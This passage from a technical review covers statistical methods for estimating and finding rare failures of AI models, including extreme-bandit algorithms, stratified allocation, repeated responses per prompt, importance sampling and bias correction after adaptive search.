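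Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, take up that application. They find that the scores of tuned models have an upper limit and bunch together just below it. Their algorithm, MaxUCB, ranks each source by its largest value so far plus a bonus of $(a\ln t/n_h)^2$, where $t$ is the number of draws so far and $a$ is a constant the user chooses. It outperformed earlier methods on four benchmarks. They argue that the impossibility proof doesn't apply to their data because it depends on distributions with almost no probability near the maximum. Rare failures do have such distributions, so MaxUCB is poorly suited to an evaluator looking for them.

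### Simpler and more general methods

Achab and colleagues show that ExtremeHunter can keep its guarantee while adapting its sampling only once. Their version, ExtremeETC ("explore then commit"), takes the same number of initial draws from every source, calculates the forecasts once and takes all remaining draws from the source with the highest forecast. It uses far less computing time than ExtremeHunter, which re-estimates a tail after every draw.

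Carpentier and Valko's bound shrinks relative to the best result but still allows the absolute regret to grow with $n$. Achab and colleagues also improve this guarantee, proving that the absolute regret of both algorithms falls to zero if $b$ is at least 1. In their test with the three sources in the table, the initial phase took about 7,000 of 100,000 draws, two thirds of them from the wrong sources. By the formula for the expected largest value, losing the draws from the wrong sources lowers the result by only 3%. The measured regret fell roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, as the theory predicts.

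The theory is less helpful about the size of the initial sample, which it sets at an unknown constant times $(\ln n)^{2(2b+1)/b}$. With $b=1$ and 100,000 draws, the logarithmic factor is 2.3 million. The initial phase in the test corresponds to a constant of about 0.001.

They also turn the problem back into an ordinary bandit problem by counting every value below a high threshold as zero. The source with the heaviest tail then has the highest average, so a standard algorithm for heavy-tailed data can find it. Any threshold above 2.2 would be enough in Carpentier and Valko's second test, but in general the right threshold depends on the unknown tails.

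Two later groups tried to avoid Pareto assumptions. In *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics*, Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky (2021) compare sources by the median of the largest value in $m$ draws, rather than by a fitted tail, where $m$ is the number of draws taken so far from the least-sampled source. Their Max-Median algorithm estimates this median as roughly the $(n_h/m)$-th largest value from a source with $n_h$ draws. The next draw usually goes to the source with the highest estimate, but with a small, shrinking probability it goes to a random source. The guarantees cover tails that are roughly exponential or roughly Pareto, and the user doesn't have to supply $b$.

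Because a single maximum is very noisy, Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, compare sources using a quantile of maxima (QoMax). They divide each source's draws into batches, take the largest value in each batch, and then take the median or another quantile of those maxima. If the batches are large enough, the chance of ranking two sources wrongly falls exponentially with the number of batches. QoMax-ETC uses this statistic to explore and then commit to one source. It requires only that one source's probability of exceeding $x$ be, for all large enough $x$, greater than any other source's by at least some fixed factor. QoMax-SDA repeatedly compares the most-sampled source with the others on equal amounts of data, and doesn't require the budget to be known in advance.

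Baudry and colleagues tested each of these methods 10,000 times, with 50,000 draws each time. The table shows the average share of draws from the source with the heaviest tail. QoMax uses the median here.

| Method | Tails assumed for the guarantee | 5 Pareto sources | 10 exponential sources | 3 sources, one mostly zeros | 5 log-normal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtremeHunter | Second-order Pareto, $b$ known | 79% | 15% | 87% | 63% |
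| ExtremeETC | Second-order Pareto, $b$ known | 71% | 13% | 79% | 55% |
| Max-Median | Roughly Pareto or exponential | 72% | 59% | 1% | 7% |
| QoMax-ETC | One source dominates | 89% | 73% | 3% | 90% |
| QoMax-SDA | Roughly Pareto or exponential | 92% | 81% | 14% | 94% |
| Equal split | None | 20% | 10% | 33% | 20% |

QoMax did best in most of the tests, even on the Pareto sources for which Carpentier and Valko designed ExtremeHunter. One exception was a test in which two of seven sources had the same tail index and differed in scale by only 10%. Max-Median allocated 86% of the draws to the better of the two, compared with about 60% for QoMax.

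The source with many zeros in Carpentier and Valko's second test shows why QoMax can fail. It has the heaviest tail, but up to a severity of 56, the source with index 1.5 exceeds any given level more often. Only about one draw in 420 from the index-1.5 source goes beyond 56, and the batches had about 11 draws each. The median of the largest value in a batch is therefore about 6.4 for the index-1.5 source and 2.9 for the right one. By the same calculation, the median would favour the right source only in batches of about 290 draws or more, while the 90% quantile needs about 44. This is consistent with Baudry and colleagues' finding that QoMax-SDA gave the right source 60% of the draws when it used the 90% quantile and at least 100 draws per batch.

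Max-Median explores too little. With the recommended settings and five sources, it makes only about nine random draws in 50,000. In at least a quarter of the repetitions with five Pareto sources, it took fewer than 35 draws from the best one. On 20 normally distributed sources, it almost never sampled the best one, although Bhatt and colleagues had reported that it did better than its competitors there. Baudry and colleagues could not explain the difference, and also point to a possible error in the proof of Max-Median's guarantee.

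These comparisons depend on how one measures success. Bhatt and colleagues found that a method can have a small extreme regret over a few thousand draws while seldom sampling the best source. The average of the largest values found is also unreliable. In the test with five Pareto sources, a few enormous values made QoMax-SDA's average 78% higher with the median than with the 90% quantile, although the two versions' results were nearly the same in 99% of repetitions.

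### From finding the largest value to estimating a risk

A method that succeeds at the extreme bandit problem puts nearly all its runs in one stratum. This finds a very severe outcome efficiently, but it leaves the other strata's contributions to overall risk almost unmeasured.

If severity in the four categories is exponential, as in the section on extreme quantiles, category D has the heaviest tail. With 10,000 runs, QoMax-ETC would do 781 runs in each category and, if it ranked them correctly, commit the rest to D, giving D 7,657 in total. The largest severity found would average about 4.1, compared with 3.0 under Neyman allocation, but the relative error of the overall failure probability would be 54% instead of 24%. Category A, which accounts for 90% of use, would show no failure 99% of the time.

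How much this matters depends on the threshold. The two Pareto strata in the previous section have weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and tail indices of 4 and 2. An explore-then-commit method with the same initial sample gives them 781 and 9,219 runs. The table compares this split with the best allocation for extrapolated tails, using the same variance formula.

| Threshold | Relative error, explore then commit | Relative error, best allocation |
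|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 18% |
| 30 | 24% | 21% |
| 100 | 29% | 29% |

Sampling towards the heaviest tail happens to be nearly optimal at a threshold of 100, where stratum 2 contributes almost all the risk. At a threshold of 10, the strata contribute about equally, and the method gives stratum 1 too few runs.

The stratum with the heaviest tail may be safer at the severity that matters. In the test with many zeros, the source with index 1.5 exceeds a severity of 20 in 1.1% of draws, compared with 0.7% for the heavier-tailed source. An evaluator who defined failure as a severity above 20 would gain little from knowing which source is more likely to exceed severities above 56.

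Extreme regret also does not account for how common each stratum is. If stratum 2 made up only one in a million uses, it would contribute 1% of the risk of exceeding 100, but ExtremeHunter would still send it nearly all the runs. An evaluator who wants to forecast the worst outcome in deployment can correct for this by replacing $n$, the number of runs in the forecast, with $w_hN$, roughly the number of inputs stratum $h$ receives in $N$ future uses. For 10 million uses and the original weights, the expected worst severity is about 69 in stratum 1 and 560 in stratum 2.

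### A combined procedure

The useful part of extreme bandits for estimation is the way they learn about tails during sampling. An evaluator can keep that part and replace the final decision, which stratum to sample, with the allocation rule for extrapolated tails:

1. Choose the severity threshold of interest, and give every stratum enough runs to fit a tail. With a fit to the top 5%, 1,000 runs provide 50 observations.
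2. Estimate each stratum's tail index and its probability of exceeding the threshold.
3. Make the estimates cautious by lowering each tail index by one standard error. A stratum with few observations then looks riskier than its data suggest.
4. Put the cautious estimates into the allocation rule, raise any stratum below its floor, and give the next batch of runs to the strata furthest below their targets.
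5. Refit the tails and repeat until the budget runs out. Calculate the final estimate from the ordinary fitted indices and the known weights.

Step 3 uses a simpler form of ExtremeHunter's optimism. With 50 observations, the standard error of a tail index is about 14% of its value. If the first fit in stratum 1 gave the true index of 4, the cautious value would be 3.4, and the estimated probability of exceeding 100 would be nine times higher. Stratum 1's target would rise from 2% of the runs to 8%. This effect shrinks as observations accumulate.

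The floor protects against a different error, in which a tail looks light because the sample contains none of the dangerous inputs. If the evaluator reserves half of the 10,000 runs for allocation in proportion to weight, stratum 1 gets 4,950 runs instead of 237. That gives a more than 99% chance of including at least one of the 1-in-1,000 dangerous inputs from the previous section, though the evaluator would still have to notice such inputs and give them their own stratum. If there are no such inputs, the relative error at a threshold of 100 rises from 29% to 39%, which is acceptable when nobody can rule them out.

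No published work appears to test this full procedure on an AI system. The closest is *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), which addresses language-model workflows that usually answer correctly but occasionally make a severe numerical error. It estimates conditional value-at-risk, the average result in a chosen worst fraction of runs. Complete runs seldom reach the steps that cause the worst errors, such as one where a tool has returned a wrong value, so the method samples individual steps instead. It starts with a uniform pilot, fits a model of what happens at each step, and calculates how strongly each step influences the tail estimate. It then allocates further samples to the steps in proportion to that influence, except for a share that it spreads uniformly. Like the full procedure, it uses a pilot, tail-based allocation and a sampling floor, but it doesn't extrapolate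 a separate tail for each category of use.

Other papers each cover one part of this approach. Angell and colleagues use extreme value theory to predict the risk of unseen requests, and suggest that their more efficient probability estimates could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, but they don't use the fitted tails to decide what to sample next. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) chooses its tests sequentially to find high-impact failures of AI agents. With a budget of 50 tests, its adaptive strategies achieved 66% to 86% of what an ideal selection would have. The paper cautions that finding more failures doesn't make them more representative, so its results can't be used as an estimate of risk.

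Reply length would suit a first test of the combined procedure because evaluators can measure it automatically and could check the extrapolated estimates against a much larger plain sample. The test would have to use thresholds well below the maximum reply length, since the tail ends abruptly there.

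## Repeated responses: estimating a rate and finding failures

The allocations so far assume that every run uses a new prompt. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the evaluator also has to decide how many responses to draw per prompt. The best number depends on whether the aim is to estimate a failure rate or to find failures.

### Variance between prompts and within a prompt

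Suppose the evaluator draws $m$ prompts at random from one stratum and $r$ responses to each. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a response to prompt $i$ fails, and $p$ the average of $p_i$ over the stratum. For a given prompt, the average of $r$ responses has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/r$. The $p_i$ themselves also vary from prompt to prompt. By the law of total variance, these two sources of variation add up, and averaging over $m$ independent prompts gives

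$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac1m\Big(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{r}\Big),\qquad \sigma_b^2=\operatorname{Var}(p_i),\quad \sigma_w^2=\mathrm E\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big].$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance within a prompt. Extra responses reduce only the within-prompt part, whereas extra prompts reduce both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses this split for language-model benchmarks.

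The two variances add up to $p(1-p)$, the variance of one response to a random prompt. The between-prompt share, $\rho=\sigma_b^2/(p(1-p))$, is called the intraclass correlation. For a fixed total of $n=mr$ responses, the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\big[1+(r-1)\rho\big].$$

This is smallest at $r=1$, so the evaluator should draw one response per prompt if new prompts are free. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a paper on tuning language models, equivalently counts $r$ responses to one prompt as $r/(1+(r-1)\rho)$ independent responses. This number never exceeds $1/\rho$, however large $r$ is.

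On ordinary benchmarks this limit is very low. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem under each of two sets of instructions. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744, so five runs of one problem gave as much information as 1.26 independent runs, and unlimited runs would give as much as 1.34. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are), and repetition would probably help more at a higher one.

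Agents vary more from run to run. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, report intraclass correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that need reasoning and tools. They also show that when between-task variance is five times within-task variance, dividing 400 runs evenly among 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than dividing them among ten. Their suggested formula for confidence intervals nevertheless treats all runs as independent. With 64 runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, this assumption would make the intervals 5.7 times too narrow for a claim about new tasks.

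For rare failures, $\rho$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the four-category example, D has a failure probability of 10%. If every prompt in D fails 10% of the time, $\rho$ is 0 and a repeated response is as informative as a response to a new prompt. If one prompt in ten always fails and the others never do, $\rho$ is 1 and repeated responses add no information. $\rho$ can't exceed the largest $p_i$ in the stratum, because the average of $p_i^2$ is at most $p$ times that largest value. When no prompt fails more than 1% of the time, ten responses to one prompt are equivalent to at least 9.17 independent ones.

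An evaluator can estimate $\rho$ cheaply by running the failed prompts again. If one response to a random prompt has failed, the probability that a second response to it also fails is

$$\frac{\mathrm E[p_i^2]}{p}=p+\rho(1-p),$$

which is close to $\rho$ when failures are rare. If 20 prompts have failed and 12 of them fail again on the next try, $\rho$ is about 0.6. The repeat runs should not count towards the failure rate, since the evaluator chose those prompts because they had failed.

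### When a new prompt costs more than a new response

New prompts aren't always free. An expert may have to write each one, or an engineer may have to build an environment for an agent to work in. Let a new prompt cost $c_p$ and each response $c_r$, so that the budget is $m(c_p+rc_r)$. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives the formula in Zhou and colleagues' paper:

$$r^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_r}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_r}} .$$

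The number of responses must be whole. Increasing it from $r$ to $r+1$ is worthwhile only if $(r^*)^2 > r(r+1)$. The table gives the best whole number.

| Intraclass correlation | Prompt costs as much as one response | As much as 10 | As much as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 31 | 99 or 100 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 9 or 10 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues say that repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a response, where their formula gives $r^*=1$. Under the whole-number rule, a second response is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a response. Misjudging this cost ratio has little effect, however. They calculate that using five responses per problem makes the confidence interval only 1.3% wider than the optimum if problems cost ten times as much as the designer assumed, and 9%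 wider if they cost a tenth as much.

Repeating prompts drawn from logs saves money mainly because the model processes each prompt only once. In *How Low Can You Go*, the prompt made up at most 512 of the 1,536 tokens in a run. Even if prompt tokens cost as much as response tokens, a second response to the same prompt would be worthwhile only if the intraclass correlation were below 0.2.

With several strata, the evaluator chooses both a number of prompts $m_h$ and a total number of responses $n_h$ in each. The variance of the overall estimate is $\sum_h w_h^2(\sigma_{b,h}^2/m_h+\sigma_{w,h}^2/n_h)$, and the two kinds of cost add up separately, so Neyman's argument applies twice:

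$$m_h\propto\frac{w_h\,\sigma_{b,h}}{\sqrt{c_p}},\qquad n_h\propto\frac{w_h\,\sigma_{w,h}}{\sqrt{c_r}} .$$

The formula allocates more prompts to strata where prompts differ more from each other, and more responses to strata where the model is less consistent when given the same prompt repeatedly. If the formula gives a stratum fewer responses than prompts, the evaluator should draw one response per prompt there.

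### A fixed set of prompts

The between-prompt variance matters because the evaluator wants to know about prompts that are not in the sample. If the question concerns only a fixed benchmark of $N$ prompts, it matters less as the sample covers more of the benchmark. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the between-prompt term for a random subset of $m$ prompts as

$$\Big(1-\frac mN\Big)\frac{S^2}{m},$$

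where $S^2$ is the variance between the benchmark's prompts. When the evaluator has used every prompt, this term is zero and only further responses can reduce the error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) follows this order on 200 questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark. Differences between questions made up 80% of the variance, so after a pilot of 30 questions its procedure first used the other 170 and only then varied the wording of the instructions.

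Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all runs of a model into one sample made the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, they couldn't distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking. A forecast of failures in deployment needs the intervals for new problems, because users will write prompts that are not in the benchmark.

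### Importance sampling for a single prompt

Angell and colleagues reduce the within-prompt variance directly by sampling from an unsafe version of the model and reweighting the responses. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling, so they can estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 responses.

The estimate is still rough when the probability is 1 in 10,000. Five hundred responses with a twentyfold gain are equivalent to 10,000 ordinary ones, which contain one harmful answer on average, so the relative error is about 100%. The estimate can still distinguish a 1-in-10,000 prompt from a 1-in-100 prompt, which is often what matters. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

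When within-prompt variance is lower, the budget is better spent on more prompts with fewer responses each. If the within-prompt variance falls by a factor of $k$, the best number of responses per prompt falls by a factor of $\sqrt k$. For example, if $\rho=0.1$ initially and each new prompt uses as much of the budget as ten responses, a fifteenfold reduction in within-prompt variance lowers the best number from nine or ten responses per prompt to two or three.

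If obtaining prompts uses none of the evaluation budget and each prompt gets a single response, importance sampling multiplies the variance of the estimated overall rate by $\rho+(1-\rho)/k$. With $k=15$, the variance falls by a factor of 13 when $\rho=0.01$ but only 1.9 when $\rho=0.5$. Importance sampling therefore helps most when failures are rare on every prompt. It helps much less when a few prompts fail nearly every time, because the evaluator still has to find those prompts.

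The method can also change how responses are divided among the prompts of a fixed set. With plain sampling, the best number of responses for prompt $i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$ when $p_i$ is small. Reducing variance by the same factor for every prompt leaves these shares unchanged, because they depend only on ratios. But Angell and colleagues find larger gains for rarer behaviour, so prompts with low failure probabilities need a smaller share than under plain sampling. If importance sampling gave every prompt the same relative error per response, the best number would be proportional to $p_i$, and a prompt that fails 100 times as often would get 100 times as many responses instead of 10 times as many.

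### Finding failures

The expected number of failures found is $\sum_h n_hp_h$. Each additional run in category $h$ adds the same amount, $p_h$, so an evaluator who only wanted to find failures would put every run into D, which has the highest failure rate, and give up estimating $P$. In the four-category example, 10,000 runs in D would find 1,000 failures on average, compared with 79 under Neyman allocation and 2 under proportional allocation.

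A thousand failures are also of little use to developers if they all have the same cause. A better objective is the number of different prompts on which the model fails at least once. If prompt $i$ gets $n_i$ responses, the expected number is

$$\sum_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^{n_i}\big].$$

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) maximises the same expression to solve as many questions as possible with a limited number of attempts. Each further response to prompt $i$ adds $p_i(1-p_i)^{n_i}$, which shrinks as $n_i$ grows, so giving each response to the prompt with the largest gain is optimal. Suppose one prompt fails half the time and another fails 1% of the time. The first six responses go to the riskier prompt, and the seventh goes to the other. If the evaluator sees each result before choosing the next run, it is even better to stop sampling a prompt after its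 first failure.

In practice the $p_i$ are unknown, and a few clean responses give little information about them. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* measures how much a test misses when each prompt gets only a few responses. Its main experiment tests two small models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. Each model answered every prompt five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times.

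| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 but at least one in 150 | 790 | 214 |

Thirty times as many responses barely changed the estimated rate but doubled or tripled the number of prompts seen to fail. The variance formula shows why the rate changed so little. If the failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, Qwen's five-response results imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.63. The same curve predicts about 1,460 failing prompts with 150 responses, close to the 1,554 observed. With that correlation, Qwen's estimated rate for new prompts of the same kind has a standard error of 0.35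 percentage points with one response per prompt, 0.29 with five and 0.28 with 150.

The number of prompts that ever fail depends heavily on how many responses the evaluator samples per prompt, so a count of failing prompts is hard to interpret without that number. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, and to 74% of them at least once when it generated 10,000 random responses per request. The ranking of models with some safety training can also change with the number of responses. Llama-3.1-8B had fewer failing requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small numbers of responses and more at large ones.

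### Choosing which clean prompts to test again

The AIRBench study also ranks the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had not failed in five responses, to decide which should get more responses. To do this, it trains a model to predict failures from the text of a prompt, using only the five-response results. It scores each prompt with a model trained without other prompts that have the same intent.

In the top 10% of this ranking, 201 of 493 prompts (41%) failed at least once in the 150-response run, compared with 16% of all the clean prompts. The top 10% therefore contained 25.4% of the hidden failures. For Gemma, it contained 18.7%. A much simpler rule did almost as well on Qwen. It ranked prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, and it found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice. The trained model found 2.5 times as many.

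This is an improvement, but about three quarters of the hidden failures lay outside the top 10%. Testing the top 10% also takes about 370 responses to find each new failing prompt. An untested prompt of the same kind fails on a single response 7.5% of the time, so finding a failing prompt that way takes about 13 responses. By the fitted beta curve, a prompt with five clean responses has only a 0.8% chance of failing on the next one. When new prompts are free, they are therefore better both for finding failing prompts and for estimating the rate. Repeated responses are useful when the set of prompts is fixed, or when even a low-probability failure on a particular prompt would be serious.

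Errors by the automatic judge make the hidden failures harder to interpret. One of the paper's authors labelled 200 responses. The judge agreed with 80% of those labels, and 19% of the responses it flagged were not failures according to the author. A prompt counts as failing if the judge flags any of its 150 responses. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of responses, independently of the prompt, 14% of harmless prompts would appear to fail in 150 responses, compared with 0.5% in five. The observed share of hidden failures for Qwen was 16%. False alarms that were independent of the prompt couldn't produce a useful ranking, so some of the pattern must have another cause. A human should still check the flagged responses before anyone treats the 790 prompts as real failures.

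### Thompson sampling over agent tasks

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* decides after each result which task to run next. It uses 70 airline customer-service scenarios and gives each an impact score from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an irreversible action. The selection method is Thompson sampling:

1. Keep a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate, based on its results so far.
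2. Draw one random value from each distribution and multiply it by the scenario's impact score.
3. Run the scenario with the highest product, then update its distribution.

A scenario can be selected because it has often produced failures or because its failure rate is still very uncertain. The full version also predicts the failure rates of untested scenarios from features such as whether the task involves a payment.

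The study replayed 824 recorded trials. With 50 trials, the full version reached 86% of the highest possible impact-weighted score, compared with 25% for a uniform rotation through the scenarios. Most of the gain came from using past failures and impact scores, since a simple rule that usually picks the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate reached 82%.

The score counts every failure, including repeated failures of the same scenario. The highest possible score at 50 trials is 250, for 50 failures with an impact of 5 each. Based on the study's cost figures, Thompson sampling produced about 44 failures in 50 trials and the uniform rotation about 22. The rotation had not yet returned to any scenario, so each of its failures came from a different one. Thompson sampling's failures could have come from far fewer scenarios, since some had up to 17 recorded trials.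 A developer who wants a list of distinct problems might prefer the uniform results.

Failures were also common here, occurring in about 43% of the uniform trials. If failures were as rare as in category A, Thompson sampling would run for a long time before finding one. Until then, without information about the scenarios' features, it would spread its trials over all of them, favouring those with high impact.

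### One budget for both aims

An evaluator using a design meant for estimation can find many more failures, with little loss of precision, by moving a small share of the runs between categories. The table shows 10,000 runs divided among the four categories in the example, where each run uses a random prompt from its category.

| Allocation | Runs in D | Expected failures | Relative error of $P$ |
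|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 | 2 | 67% |
| Neyman | 607 | 79 | 24% |
| 90% Neyman, 10% extra in D | 1,546 | 171 | 25% |
| Half Neyman, half extra in D | 5,304 | 539 | 33% |
| Half proportional, half extra in D | 5,005 | 501 | 70% |
| All in D | 10,000 | 1,000 | No estimate |

Moving 10% of the runs to D more than doubles the number of failures and raises the relative error by less than one percentage point. All the runs still count towards the estimate, because each is a random draw within its category.

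A search within a category is different. If the evaluator follows up a failure by trying similar prompts, those prompts are no longer a random sample of the category. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, solves this problem by choosing every test at random with a known probability. With probability $1-\alpha$, the evaluator draws a prompt from ordinary use, and with probability $\alpha$ from whatever distribution the search currently favours. If a prompt has frequency $f_i$ in ordinary use and the search would choose it with probability $g_i$, its weight is

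$$\frac{f_i}{(1-\alpha)f_i+\alpha g_i}\le\frac1{1-\alpha}.$$

This is inverse-probability weighting, so the average of weight times outcome stays unbiased even if the search changes after every result. Because the weights are capped, the variance is at most about $1/(1-\alpha)$ times that of plain sampling. With $\alpha=0.5$ it can at most double, as it would if the evaluator discarded the half of the runs spent on searching. If the search finds the risky prompts, the variance is lower.

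Asiaee's experiments suggest that a poorly chosen search saves no tests. They compare a small neural network with simplified versions of it and count each disagreement as a failure. Showing that agreement was above 90% took a median of 1,217 tests with plain sampling, 1,708 with a fixed search distribution and 3,800 with one that learned from past failures. Plain sampling also had the lowest median for showing that agreement was below 70%, at 88 tests, compared with 201 for the fixed distribution and 118 for the learned one. Each median comes from only five repetitions, and disagreements were common, at about 8% of tests in the first comparison and 45% in the second.

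When the selection probabilities are unknown, as when human testers invent attacks, the evaluator has to split the budget between searching for failures and random sampling, and estimate $P$ only from the random samples. Reserving 20% of the runs for the search raises the relative error by 12%. The evaluator can still use what the search finds to define new strata for the next evaluation.

The two parts can share a surrogate. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses one statistical model to predict scores from a prompt's content or from other models' results on it. To estimate the average, the method tests the prompt that would most reduce the uncertainty about the average. To find failures, it tests the prompt with the most uncertain predicted score among those likely to fail. For the average, it needed 8 to 65 times fewer tests than other methods to get within one percentage point.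 That margin is far too loose for rare failures, because with the example's $P$ of 0.02%, an evaluator could meet it by answering zero without running any tests.

### Reusing the results of a search

The raw failure rate in a search can be badly wrong. In the airline study, about 87% of trials failed under Thompson sampling, twice the rate under uniform rotation. Averaging the failure rates of the individual scenarios or prompts removes most of this distortion, but those rates can also be biased.

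The direction of the bias depends on what triggers more runs. Methods that give more runs to prompts that fail often, such as the plug-in rule, make the estimated rates too low. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) analyses this downward bias for standard bandit algorithms. Giving more runs to prompts with no failures so far makes the estimates too high. Suppose a prompt fails 10% of the time, and the evaluator draws 150 more responses only if the first five are clean. If any of the first five fails, the estimate stays at 20% or more because there are no further runs to correct it. If all five are clean, the final estimate is near 10%. The average estimate is therefore 15.7%. Using only the first five responses to estimate the rate avoids the problem.

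Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias if the selection probabilities are known, but *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) shows that the estimates may not be normally distributed even in large samples, which makes the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors unreliable. The variance is also high when some selection probabilities are small. *Online Multi-Armed Bandits with Adaptive Inference* (2021) describes a remedy, the doubly robust estimator. It starts from a prediction based on earlier results and applies the large weights only to the difference between the outcome and that prediction. If a category has had no failures, the prediction is zero, so the estimator doesn't help until the first failure appears or a surrogate supplies a better prediction.

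Another way to reuse the data is to model how failure probabilities vary between prompts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives more attempts to harder problems and fits a beta distribution to the results. It argues that the fit remains valid under this adaptive sampling, because the number of attempts depends only on results already in the data and so doesn't change which distribution fits them best. The prompts must still be a random sample from ordinary use, and the beta shape must be roughly right. In the AIRBench data, the beta fit gave the number of failing prompts to within 7%, but estimates of rare failures depend on the part of the distribution near zero, which is the hardest part to check.

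Software testers face the same problem with fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs and often build on inputs that gave interesting results. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes borrowing corrections from ecology, where researchers who find a rare species search the surrounding area more closely, then use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator to adjust for the extra searching. *STADS* (2018) treats each new kind of program behaviour as a species and estimates the chance that the next test will reveal another one. For independent runs, a standard estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If three kinds of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 random runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 3 in 10,000. In the *STADS* experiments, the bias from adaptive search was large early in a campaign and shrank as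 new discoveries became less frequent.
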